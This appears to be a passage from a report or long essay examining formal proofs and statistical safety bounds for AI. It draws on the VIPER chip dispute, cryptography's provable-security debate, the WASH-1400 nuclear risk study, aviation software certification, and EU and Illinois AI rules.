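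Charter sued the Ministry in the High Court in January 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The Ministry contested this vigorously, and Charter went into liquidation before the case could be heard, so no judge ruled on whether VIPER had been proved correct. An MP asked that June about the consequences of the Ministry's statements on VIPER's reliability, and the minister had nothing to add to an earlier answer, according to Hansard (1991).

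The published documents make the overstatement easy to establish, but intent is harder. RSRE knew in 1986 that the proof was unfinished, and it received Cohn's critical report in May 1988. Yet the registration form for its VIPER symposium that September still mentioned a proof that the chip conformed to its specification. Someone may have printed the form before the report arrived, or may not have understood how this claim differed from what had been proved. Charter had used the same sentence in a 1987 brochure, and said that it didn't see Cohn's findings until mid-1989. It may have been misled by the claim while also spreading it. A trial might have produced the letters and memos needed to establish intent.

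After the lawsuit collapsed, Martyn Thomas, the head of a software company, defended VIPER by saying that mathematicians rarely write out fully formal proofs either. This is true, but an informal proof still has to cover every case. Cohn had described some of VIPER's additions and comparisons as "neither obviously correct nor incorrect", so VIPER's proof had gaps even by the standard for informal proofs.

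### Four premises

The argument that overstated guarantees are harmful, and not merely irritating, has four premises.

1. People who hear a guarantee forget its conditions.
2. Developers gain when this happens.
3. Few outsiders can check the claim.
4. The guarantee takes the place of stronger safeguards.

If all four hold, an overstated guarantee could leave the public worse off than no guarantee at all, while the developer profits.

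VIPER supports the premise that conditions get forgotten. Cohn explains that they get lost because an advertisement, unlike a formal theorem, doesn't have to state its assumptions. Defenders of GS AI can reply that most GS AI researchers publish their conditions, and that the definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes every guarantee relative to a world model. This is a good answer to a charge of deceit, but it doesn't show that readers will remember the conditions, because RSRE also disclosed that its proof was unfinished. Specialists did read the details, however, as the NASA review shows.

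Developers may gain less from an overstated guarantee than they expect. A claim of proof helped VIPER win good press and a licensee, but it later led to a lawsuit and questions in Parliament. By the time of the lawsuit, only one defence project and one civil project had adopted VIPER. Many buyers preferred familiar chips, even with known bugs, and VIPER was too slow and simple for many uses. A developer might still gain a lot if a regulator accepted a certificate without checking the evidence behind it, or if the developer was paid before the criticism began.

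Outsiders could check only part of VIPER because the manufacturers treated the gate-level descriptions as proprietary. Finding the gaps elsewhere took specialists, who succeeded largely because RSRE had published so much of the design and commissioned outside proofs. Cohn would have had nothing to refute in an assurance such as "our engineers tested it thoroughly." Publishing a precise claim makes an exaggeration easier to expose, though in this case customers had already committed money before specialists exposed it.

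The weakest premise is that guarantees displace other safeguards. John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, wrote in his foreword to Brock and Hunt's report that its designers put almost as much effort into guarding against hardware faults as into proving the design. The chip stopped when it detected an error, and a later version could run in pairs that checked each other. Similarly, GS AI's supporters want monitors that watch a system while it runs.

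Displacement would be serious if it happened, even with a correct bound. Suppose a braking system would cause a collision in one drive in 2,000, and a separate monitor would prevent nine out of ten of these. A regulator who sees a bound of 0.001 on the probability of a collision per drive and decides that the monitor is unnecessary makes collisions ten times as common, even though the bound is correct. To show that displacement happens, critics would need a case where somebody removed or refused to fund a safeguard because of a guarantee. There is no such decision in the published accounts of VIPER, and no VIPER chip was known to have failed when the Ministry commented in 1990.

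Even if all four premises were true, they would count against the claim, not the method. Brock and Hunt said they admired the VIPER project and found its use of formal methods encouraging. They wanted either a complete proof or a more modest description.

### Moving the problem around

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticises several proposals for formally verified AI. He maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests software on randomly chosen inputs. He says he likes formal verification as part of a portfolio, but he thinks many papers "substantially over-claim". He doesn't suggest that anyone means to deceive.

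His first objection is that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for current verification tools. Some proofs simplify the task by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact, which he thinks makes their conclusions irrelevant. His second objection is that we only partly understand the real world, so GS AI's supporters still have to show that their world model matches it. In his view, this moves the problem without solving it, and the time would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. He welcomes the use of AI to write verified software, but doubts that it can replace work on the safety of AI itself. People will still want machine learning where it works better, and a simple loop is enough to turn a passive AI tool into an agent.

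A contributor to two of the proposals he criticises replied online that formal methods are underrated. The contributor accepted that proofs about the internals of a large language model are unlikely to be practical. The proposals instead have a gatekeeper check a proof about each action.

They also disagree about DNA synthesis machines. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to be asking for proof that a DNA sequence is harmless to humans, which he says would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The reply is that a biosafety board would list permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine can't make anything else. That is far more feasible, but it partly supports Hatfield-Dodds's complaint, because the board must now answer the hard question of which sequences are safe. I think this approach is still worthwhile, since outsiders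 can read a list and argue about it, but proving that a machine makes only what is on the list establishes much less than proving that the machine is safe.

The reply goes too far in the other direction by claiming that a complex system without a formal proof is very likely to be unsafe. Flight software is a counterexample, since its safety record rests largely on careful development and review. An AI system may have to withstand much cleverer attackers than flight software does, which is a reason to want proofs but doesn't show that every other method fails.

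Sampling avoids the first objection because the assessor only has to run the network, and the network can use the same rounded numbers in the test as on the road. The second objection applies to sampled bounds as much as to proofs.

### "Provable security"

Cryptographers have had a similar debate. A "provably secure" system usually comes with a proof that anyone who could break it could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is very hard. The proof depends on that belief and on a definition of what counts as breaking the system.

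In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2007) examined several typical provable-security results. Some agreed with common sense, but for others they found simple, convincing reasons to reject what the "proof" seemed to show. They concluded that presenting cryptography as theorems and proofs often leads to "confusing and misleading" papers.

Goldreich (2006) responded fiercely in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, which he labelled an opinion paper. He wrote that it felt "ridiculous" to answer such a claim, and accused Koblitz and Menezes of philosophical errors and of misunderstanding decades of research. On the essay's web page, he called their claims "utterly wrong".

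Richard Lipton, also a theorist, was more sympathetic. In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010), he wrote that Koblitz had made "some serious points". Lipton had once met a designer who believed that a certain formula expressed the security of his operating system. Lipton showed him that the formula was true of any function, so a proof of it would have been correct but would have shown nothing about the system. The designer was unperturbed and said they would have to find another formula.

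Koblitz and Menezes later reviewed fifteen years of their own criticism in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*. The problems they cover include incomplete descriptions of the system and inadequate definitions of security. In a "side-channel" attack, for example, an attacker learns a secret by measuring something like how long a computer takes to respond. If the definition covers only attackers who see the messages and nothing else, the secret can leak even though the proof is valid.

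A proof can also be too weak to matter. Suppose it shows that anyone with an attack could solve the hard problem in a trillion times as many steps as the attack takes. If the fastest known solution takes $10^{24}$ steps, the proof gives grounds to rule out only attacks that take fewer than

$$\frac{10^{24}}{10^{12}} = 10^{12}$$

steps. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 17 minutes for that many. The system may be much harder to break in practice, but a customer who reads "provably secure" probably expects the proof to cover more than the first quarter of an hour.

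Calling a statistical bound a "guarantee" can mislead even when the mathematics is correct. Goldreich is right that theorems can be valuable even if people oversell them, but that doesn't answer the complaint about the label.

### From proofs to statistical bounds

Lipton's meaningless formula has a close equivalent in simulation. Suppose a programmer specifies that the distance between two cars must never fall below zero, and the simulator calculates distance as a number that can't be negative. Every drive will pass, even if the cars crash. After 3,000 drives, the assessor can correctly report that the violation probability is below 0.001, but this provides no evidence about how often the cars crash. A simple precaution is to simulate a deliberate crash and check that the program records a violation.

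In other ways, a statistical bound is harder to oversell than a proof. VIPER's proof was missing steps, so it established nothing about whether the gates met the specification. An unfinished test still supports a weaker claim. If the budget runs out after 1,000 clean drives, for reasons unrelated to the results, the 95% limit is 0.003 instead of 0.001.

A statistical bound also comes with a number. To turn "below 0.001 in this simulator, with 95% confidence" into "guaranteed safe", somebody has to remove the limit, the simulator and the confidence level, and anyone who compares the two sentences can see what is missing. But "proved correct" can look complete even when half the proof is absent, which is one reason it took experts to find the problem with VIPER.

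Checking the number itself requires access to the simulator. Another computer can recheck a finished proof step by step, but nobody can confirm a sampled limit from a list of clean drives alone. An outsider can find out a good deal by repeating the test. If the system really fails in 1% of simulated drives, the chance of another 3,000 clean drives is

$$0.99^{3{,}000} \approx 8 \times 10^{-14}$$

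so a single repetition would almost certainly expose the error. It would not reveal that the simulator has no fog. For that, the outsider needs data from real roads.

The Ministry of Defence eventually adopted more careful language in a standard for safety-critical software, issued in April 1991. According to MacKenzie, the standard distinguished a "Formal Proof" from a "Rigorous Argument" and stated that a rigorous argument was no substitute for a formal proof. A standard for AI could make a similar distinction by reserving "sound bound" for results with no sampling error and requiring "upper confidence limit" for the rest. A developer who then advertised 3,000 clean simulated drives as a sound bound would find it hard to defend the term as a matter of interpretation.

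## Do explicit bounds improve on informal evaluation?

Developers can overstate the results of any safety method, so defenders of statistical bounds compare them with the main current alternative, informal evaluation. In an informal evaluation, people test an AI system, try to provoke bad behaviour and give a judgement without stating a limit on how often the system fails. Defenders prefer bounds for four reasons, all of which critics dispute. The developer has to state the assumptions behind a bound, other people can repeat the calculation, later failures can show that the bound was wrong, and a regulator can compare it with a threshold chosen in advance.

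### Risk in words

The developer of a large language model usually publishes a system card describing how it tested the model and what risks remain. The card often sums up a risk in a word such as "low". That judgement may be sound, since the developer knows the model better than anyone outside. But readers can't tell whether "low" means one harmful answer in a thousand conversations or one in a million, or what test result would have changed the rating.

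Much of the evidence comes from red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers who find nothing may have missed something. Users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. A sampled bound would not necessarily have helped, because users who hunt for weaknesses don't pick prompts at random.

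Developers also rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and these sometimes turn out to contain bad questions or faulty marking. A numerical limit can at least be corrected for such faults, whereas nobody can say how far they should move a rating of "low". A perfect score on 520 harmful prompts, as in Kaur's example, gives a 95% upper limit of 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers. If an auditor later finds that the marking program detects only half of all harmful answers, the limit doubles to about 1.15%.

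More careful informal assessments leave a lot out too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies relevant to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Researchers often claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without saying how safe the baseline was or how many failures would be too many. Many didn't say whether their evidence was independent, recent or reproducible, and at most a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring after release. Most of the studies are research papers, so a developer's own files may well contain details that the papers omit.

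One type of argument in Lee and colleagues' catalogue has two premises: the system follows the company's safety framework, and no system that follows this framework poses an unacceptable risk. The logic is valid, but an outsider would mainly want evidence for the second premise, and the argument includes none.

For some systems, a bound can't realistically replace informal evaluation. Ammann concedes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. An assessor can still bound how often a chatbot gives harmful answers to prompts of a specified kind, but the developer will need informal evaluation for everything else. Dalrymple and colleagues want to fund both kinds of work, since cheap tests are available now and stronger methods may not be ready in time.

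### Assumptions in the open

A programmer who simulates 3,000 drives has to decide how often it rains and how hard other drivers brake. Anyone who can read the program can find these choices and object to them. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this makes democratic oversight easier. In other safety-critical industries, developers have to specify the premises behind their risk figures, and regulators and the public can reject those they find unacceptable. Ammann adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, whether or not anybody writes them down.

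However, a simulator's code contains only the conditions that the programmer remembered to include, so an inspector can read every line and still approve a simulator that lacks fog.

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an online essay defending the approach, illustrates both the advantage and the problem. The proposed car would combine formally verified basic software, sensors with known failure rates, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for what a car must do to avoid causing accidents. The original text claimed that if others obey the law, such cars will have accidents only when their sensors are wrong. Later insertions add the conditions that no pedestrian jumps out in front of the car away from a crossing and that no meteor or lightning strikes. Another correction changes "have" accidents to "cause" accidents, which matters to passengers because a car can crash without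 being at fault.

So the first version claimed too much, even though its author was trying to set out the conditions. But an incomplete list of conditions is still useful, as long as nobody assumes it is complete. A reader who sees other drivers on the list can easily ask about pedestrians, while "We tested the car extensively" doesn't mention any conditions the reader could question.

### Repeating the calculation

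Dalrymple and colleagues hope that safety certificates will help parties who don't trust each other. They compare the certificates to nuclear treaties, which countries could ratify partly because each side was able to verify what the others were doing. Ammann argues that if a company's promise not to cross a red line rests on red-teaming, outsiders can hardly check it unless the company shares a lot of sensitive data.

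This argument works best for formal proofs. To recheck a sampled bound, an auditor needs the simulator and the AI system, and a company may refuse access to either. The auditor also has to know that the tested system is the one on sale. Ammann would use cryptography to tie each certificate to a particular system running on hardware that others can trust. For the braking system, a digital fingerprint could show that the manufacturer installed the tested software, but it wouldn't reveal that someone had mounted the camera at the wrong angle.

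An auditor who does get access can catch a large exaggeration with relatively few runs. Two violations in 300 fresh runs would be strong evidence against a limit of 0.001, because a system exactly at the limit would produce two or more less than 4% of the time. A system that fails in 1% of runs would produce at least two violations about 80% of the time, but one that fails in 0.2% of runs would do so only about 12% of the time. A tenth of the original number of runs will therefore usually expose a tenfold error but not a twofold one.

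A regulator can also hire its own red team to repeat an informal evaluation. The team may well find new problems, but these can't easily contradict the developer's conclusion, because one more harmful answer is compatible with almost any meaning of "low".

Expertise is harder to provide than computing time. Running the simulator again takes little skill, but someone has to notice that the simulated road is never icy, which takes an engineer who knows about braking and probably a statistician.

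### Failures on the road

If the bound of 0.001 also holds on real roads, a fleet that makes 10,000 independent drives should have at most ten violations on average, and the chance of 16 or more is below 5%. If the real rate is 0.002, that chance rises to about 84%. A large fleet could therefore discredit the bound within a day or so. This wouldn't require any crashes, because each car can record its own violations of the distance rule.

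Critics object that nobody can refute a much smaller bound in time to matter. Whether a false claim of one failure in a billion can be refuted in time depends on how far the true failure rate exceeds the claimed one.

| True failure rate per drive | Average wait for the first failure at 10,000 drives a day |
|---|---|
| One in a billion, as claimed | 274 years |
| One in 100 million | 27 years |
| One in a million | 100 days |
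| One in 10,000 | 1 day |

If the claim were true, the chance of any failure in the first 100 days would be only one in a thousand, so a single early failure would be strong evidence against it. The objection therefore holds for moderate errors but not for very large ones. It remains serious where the first failure could be a catastrophe, because the evidence that the bound was wrong would then arrive too late to help.

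The developer can also respond to any number of failures on the road by saying, truthfully, that the bound was correct for the simulator. To make the claim refutable, the developer has to say in advance what the claim implies for real drives and after how many violations the developer will withdraw it. A developer could attach a similar rule to a rating of "low", but specifying a number of failures would give the word a numerical meaning.

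### A threshold fixed in advance

Dalrymple and colleagues want society to be able to set a required level of safety, such as a maximum number of accidents of a given size per year. They cite bridges as an example: about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with a later failure rate of less than 0.4% per decade. They credit better engineering theory for this improvement, so the example shows that a failure rate can be used to measure progress, but not that publishing the rate made bridges safer.

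A threshold is useful only if developers compare the right number with it. Lee and colleagues give an example in which an organisation accepts a risk score of up to 0.25, and a new system with an estimated score of 0.18 passes. If that score were a failure rate based on 18 failures in 100 tests, the 95% upper limit would be about 0.255, which is above the threshold. If a regulator requires the upper limit, rather than the estimate, to meet the threshold, a developer who has tested too little is less likely to get a system approved.

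Under this rule, if the threshold is 0.001 and the assessor runs 3,000 drives, a single violation means failure, so even a system with a true violation rate well below the threshold may not pass.

| True violation rate | Chance of passing with 3,000 clean drives |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 74% |
| 0.0005 | 22% |
| 0.0009 | 7% |
| 0.001 | 5% |
| 0.002 | 0.2% |

A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build a system roughly ten times better than the threshold, or agree with the regulator on a longer test that allows some violations. This is a good incentive as long as the regulator registers each test before it begins, so that a company can't hide failed attempts.

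Critics invoke Goodhart's law, which Dalrymple and colleagues quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, a company might adjust its software to keep the required distance from the car in front in a way that endangers the car behind. Informal evaluation carries the same risk, since developers can train a model on questions like those in a well-known benchmark. A drawback specific to numerical thresholds is that a company gains nothing from making its system safer once it has passed.

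### One in five billion

Nuclear regulators have been arguing about explicit risk figures for half a century. The Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, was the first full probabilistic assessment of nuclear power plants. The US Atomic Energy Commission started it in 1972, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the final report in October 1975. The American Nuclear Society's history *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes an official, Stephen Hanauer, who wondered beforehand, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

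The study combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safety system and works backwards to the broken parts or human errors that could cause it. In an invented example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in 1,000 attempts, the model predicts an accident once in a million years, provided that nothing causes both failures. As in GS AI, the results depended on a model, and they came with error ranges instead of a single confidence level.

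The NRC was much less cautious in public. Hendrie (1979), a policy statement that the NRC's chairman sent to Congress, reproduced parts of the 1975 press release. The release put the chance that a reactor accident would kill a person living near a plant at one in five billion per year. It also described nuclear plants as about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. The NRC's chairman at the time of the release called the report "soundly based and impressive".

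After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings, the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote that they could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the error ranges were, in general, "greatly understated". They blamed a lack of data, poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying events that disable several parts at once. They were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes contributed as little to the risk as the study concluded.

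Lewis later explained the point about uncertainty on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. The interviewer asked whether the findings might be right, but with no way to measure whether they were, and Lewis answered, "That's exactly right." By the rule of three, direct evidence for a limit of one accident in a million years of reactor operation would take three million years of operation without an accident, which a hundred reactors would need 30,000 years to accumulate.

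The reviewers nevertheless called the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more widely. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could justify high confidence that a core melt was much less likely than experience alone could show.

Researchers at the Electric Power Research Institute had reached a more favourable view. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* defends it, arguing that the figures were most likely pessimistic and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. The institute is funded by the industry and had an obvious interest in the answer. Still, further data might settle a disagreement over a factor of four, but not one over whether reactors are "very safe".

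### What the regulator did with the numbers

In January 1979 the NRC accepted the reviewers' findings. It withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary, which Lewis thought was written as a public statement that reactors were safe, and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Chilk (1979), in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, relayed instructions for staff to send out future copies of the study only with the critical review and the new policy statement. Staff were also not to use the overall figures in comparisons with other risks without indicating their wide uncertainty. This was a sensible way to restore the missing caveats, but the original had already been circulating for more than three years.

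Critics can find support in how the NRC's own staff used the study. Lewis (1979), a staff lawyer with the same surname as the chairman, sent a licensing appeal board a set of papers that included an internal survey from December 1978. The survey found only a few cases where the study had played a substantive role in licensing. But it also found that most correspondence about the study "does not properly qualify the uncertainties", and it raised the question of whether people had improperly used the results to allay safety concerns.

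In one of two especially relevant cases, a consultant raised concerns about the reliability of a power supply, and staff used the study to confirm that the public had adequate protection and that work on the problem was moving fast enough. Critics fear that guarantees will displace safeguards, and this case comes close to that, although the staff cited the study to support their own conclusion. In the other case, staff used the study's estimate of the overall probability of a core melt as a benchmark when they proposed a safety objective. The NRC soon declared that estimate unreliable, but it had already helped to shape a threshold.

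The study was more useful for ranking dangers than for measuring the total risk. It identified human errors and small coolant leaks as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. Six months later, in March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Coolant escaped, the operators misread the situation, and part of the reactor core melted. Even without an accurate figure for the overall risk, the study had given reason to pay more attention to such accidents.

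In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using probabilistic methods more, as far as the methods and data allowed, to complement its traditional engineering rules. Its *Description of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains that the agency now combines numerical probabilities with qualitative engineering judgement.

The nuclear record supports using explicit figures, but only when institutions can scrutinize them. WASH-1400 gave its reviewers definite claims to test, and they found serious faults. They also called the report "inscrutable" because its calculations were so hard to follow from beginning to end. Correcting the public record took a congressman, seven experts and more than a year of work. A bound would offer much less protection if an AI company published it without the supporting material, in a country with no comparable reviewers.

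### What an auditor needs to see

WASH-1400 shows that a probability is of little use to a reader who can't follow the calculation. An auditor needs at least seven things for the braking system.

| Item | Entry for the braking system | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The simulator's code, its version and the data behind its weather and traffic | The bound is only about this model |
| Specification | The minimum distance and the program that detects violations | "Safe" could otherwise mean anything |
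| Sampling scheme | 3,000 independent drives, a number fixed beforehand | Repeated scenes or early stopping would invalidate the formula |
| Confidence level | 95%, for this one test | The same drives support different limits at different levels |
| Discarded runs | Every drive left out, with the reason, and all earlier tests | The missing drives may be the dangerous ones |
| Who ran it | The assessor, who paid for the test and who chose the scenes | A developer has an interest in the result |
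| Expiry date | A date, and the changes that would end the claim sooner | Software and traffic both change |

Discarded runs are easy to overlook and can greatly change a bound. Suppose the assessor started 3,030 drives and left out 30 because the simulator crashed. The crashes may be harmless bugs, but a simulator could also crash because two cars have ended up in the same place. If all 30 were violations, the 95% upper limit would be about 0.013 instead of 0.001. An auditor who can see the 30 files may be able to find out what caused the crashes in an afternoon.

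The expiry date is particularly important for AI products that rely on another company's model. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may update the model in ways the business using it can't control. A bound for the old version would then no longer apply, and the business might not know. The supplier could prevent this by keeping the tested version available or announcing each change.

Some of this information may be commercially sensitive. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties examine safety cases before approval, and that a registry store the verified versions. An examiner could then see a company's simulator without the company publishing it, but the public would have to trust the examiner.

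### Recording the doubts

A safety case puts these details into a larger argument. Many authors divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. The main claim might be that the braking system is acceptably safe on motorways in clear weather. An argument breaks this down into smaller claims about the camera, the software and the brakes, and explains why together they are enough to support the main claim. The 3,000 drives are evidence for only one of the smaller claims, so a reader can see how much of the case doesn't depend on them.

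Lee and colleagues want every safety case to state its thresholds, its standards for evidence and the events that require a new assessment. This would fix many of the omissions they found in the literature, but it wouldn't strengthen a weak argument. People who write a safety case also usually want to conclude that the system is safe.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby try to counter this tendency in Assurance 2.0, their method for building safety cases. Authors must look for reasons their own argument might be wrong, called defeaters. They must then either answer each one or keep it in the case as a residual doubt and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. A reviewer can see which doubts the authors considered and judge how well they dealt with them.

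For the braking system, one defeater might be that the simulator treats wet roads as dry. The developer could measure braking distances in the rain, correct the simulator and run the test again. Another might be that the test included only 30 foggy drives. The developer could restrict the claim to clear weather and prevent drivers from using the system in fog.

A third doubt is that the program that looks for violations may miss some. The assessor could stage 100 violations of different kinds and check that the program catches them all. If it does, the 95% upper limit on the share it misses is about 3%, provided that the staged violations resemble real ones. The limit on the violation rate would rise only from 0.0010 to about 0.00103, but the confidence level would fall from 95% to 90%. The staged violations might still be unrealistic, but readers would know about this doubt and could suggest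 better ones.

### "Guaranteed safe to one in a thousand"

A developer might want to advertise the result of the 3,000 drives as "guaranteed safe to one in a thousand". The phrase doesn't specify whether the thousand are drives, miles or years, and it leaves out the distance rule, the simulator and the confidence level. With invented details for the laboratory and the dates, the test would support this claim:

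> In March 2026, an independent laboratory ran version 2.1 of the braking software in 3,000 independent simulated drives in clear weather. The car never violated the minimum distance to the car in front. If the simulator represents real driving correctly, the probability of a violation is below 0.001 per drive, with 95% confidence. The laboratory chose the number of drives in advance, discarded none and ran no other tests of this version. The result does not cover fog, collisions from behind or later versions. It expires in March 2027, but we will withdraw it sooner if cars on the road record 16 or more violations in their first 10,000 drives.

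The promise to withdraw the claim gives the developer something to lose if the simulator is wrong. It also commits the manufacturer to recording violations on the road, which it might not otherwise do.

This is too long for an advertisement, but it could appear in the safety case and on the manufacturer's website. The advertisement could say "no violations in 3,000 simulated drives", which is shorter than "guaranteed safe to one in a thousand" and would still be true if the simulator were wrong.

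## How do regulators and courts treat probabilistic safety claims?

A developer can cite 3,000 simulated drives without a failure in an application for approval or in an advertisement, and different laws apply to each. Regulators who approve dangerous products accept failure probabilities as part of the evidence, but none appears to treat a statistical bound alone as enough to approve an AI system. Authorities that police advertising consider how buyers would understand a claim and whether the tests support that meaning. A developer can therefore calculate a bound correctly and still break the law by describing it misleadingly.

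### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

AI proposals often borrow their target from aviation. In the United States and Europe, any failure that could destroy a large passenger aircraft has to be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this number from accident records. Older aircraft had a serious accident about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and they assumed that an aircraft could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways. An equal share for each gives

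$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

All 100 failures together could therefore still cause an accident once in ten million hours.

Levy and Perl apply the same target to a car's braking camera. But that target reflects how often aircraft used to crash and how many ways they can fail, so a regulator applying the same reasoning to cars would start from road accidents. The European Commission did roughly this in a 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles. The regulation suggests an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on accident data, and manufacturers may use another criterion if they can justify it.

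By the rule of three, confirming this limit from driving records alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years for a thousand vehicles driving day and night. The Commission doesn't require that evidence before approval. Manufacturers instead have to pass tests in a range of traffic scenarios, let inspectors audit how they manage safety, and report on their vehicles once they are in use.

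### Flight software has no failure rate

Engineers can measure how often a pump fails, and because pumps wear out at different times, a second pump protects against failure of the first. A second computer running the same program doesn't protect against mistakes in that program, because both computers have them.

Aviation engineers therefore leave software failure rates out of the calculation. They give each program a level from A to E according to the worst effect a failure could have. DO-178C, the current standard for airborne software, sets the work required at each level. A Level A program, whose failure could be catastrophic, has to meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 at Level D. Developers trace each requirement to the code and to the tests. At Level A they also have to show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, if the engines may reverse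 their thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, the tests must show that the thrust doesn't reverse when either condition is missing.

Under DO-178C, a program that meets all 71 objectives still doesn't receive a failure rate. The standard states that a software level doesn't imply a failure rate, and it gives no guidance on estimating one because its drafters didn't have enough confidence in the available methods. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about testing.

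Aviation's target applies to what the aircraft must do, and nobody measures the software against it, so it is a poor precedent for the sampled certificate that Levy and Perl propose. The ordinary certification process doesn't work for neural networks either, because nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. According to Levy and Perl, the European standards body EUROCAE has set up a working group, in coordination with the EU's aviation regulator, to look for another way to certify them.

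The aviation process also has a limit that matters for AI. It checks that software meets its requirements, but those requirements can be wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software did what its designers had specified when it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The designers had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

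### Thresholds in the EU AI Act

Levy and Perl argue that Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act require evidence of safety without specifying its form. They are mostly right, but the Act comes closer to requiring statistical evidence than they suggest. Under Article 9, developers of high-risk systems must reduce the risks they identify until they judge the remaining risk acceptable, and must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and developers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use.

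The Act sets no values for these thresholds and no confidence level. Article 9 also doesn't settle whether the observed error rate or its upper limit has to meet the threshold. Technical standards written to support the Act could do so.

The product could also go on sale without an outsider checking the calculation. Levy and Perl say independent assessment bodies could repeat their test, which would answer the objection that developers largely certify themselves. But for credit scoring and most other high-risk uses on the Act's list, the developer does the assessment itself. A bank buying a credit-scoring system could demand an independent test in the contract, but the Act doesn't require one.

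Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act don't apply directly to braking cameras like the one in Levy and Perl's case study. The Act leaves cars and aircraft to the existing rules for approving them, and the Commission only has to take the AI requirements into account when it updates those rules. For the systems the articles do cover, a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. European regulators have therefore had little occasion to say whether a particular statistical bound would satisfy Article 9.

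### "Moderate" or a percentage

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone make a chemical weapon or humans losing control of the model.

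Companies may express the estimate in numbers or in words. The chapter's examples include a rating such as "moderate" and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. One company could therefore submit a 95% confidence limit on how often sampled attacks get past its safeguards, while a competitor could meet the same duty with a one-word rating.

Before they proceed with a model, the companies must also decide which risks they will accept. They usually define tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached. Companies must then leave a safety margin for errors in their assessment, and may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable.

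A company can define a tier in measurable terms without measuring the risk itself. For example, it might set a tier at 80% on a test of laboratory knowledge. An auditor can confirm that a model scored 70%, but that score doesn't give the probability that someone will use the model to make a weapon, which also depends on how many people try, what else they need and how well the safeguards work. The company sets the tiers and the margin itself, though it has to justify them to the EU's AI Office.

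### What auditors in Illinois will check

Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers frontier models, defined as general models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither California nor New York required this at the time, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

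The developer publishes a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses risks and reduces them. The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, including by following that framework, and examines its internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to calculate how likely the model is to cause harm, and a developer could pass the audit with a framework that contains no probabilities.

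| Topic | Required by the Illinois act | Not required |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | The developer describes how it sets its own | A maximum probability of harm |
| Evidence | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | A sampling scheme or confidence level |
| Auditor's conclusion | Whether the developer substantially complied | Whether the model is safe |
| Auditor's independence | No financial interest, no payment that depends on the result | Appointment by the state |
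| Access | Everything reasonably necessary, without redactions | Publication of the full report |

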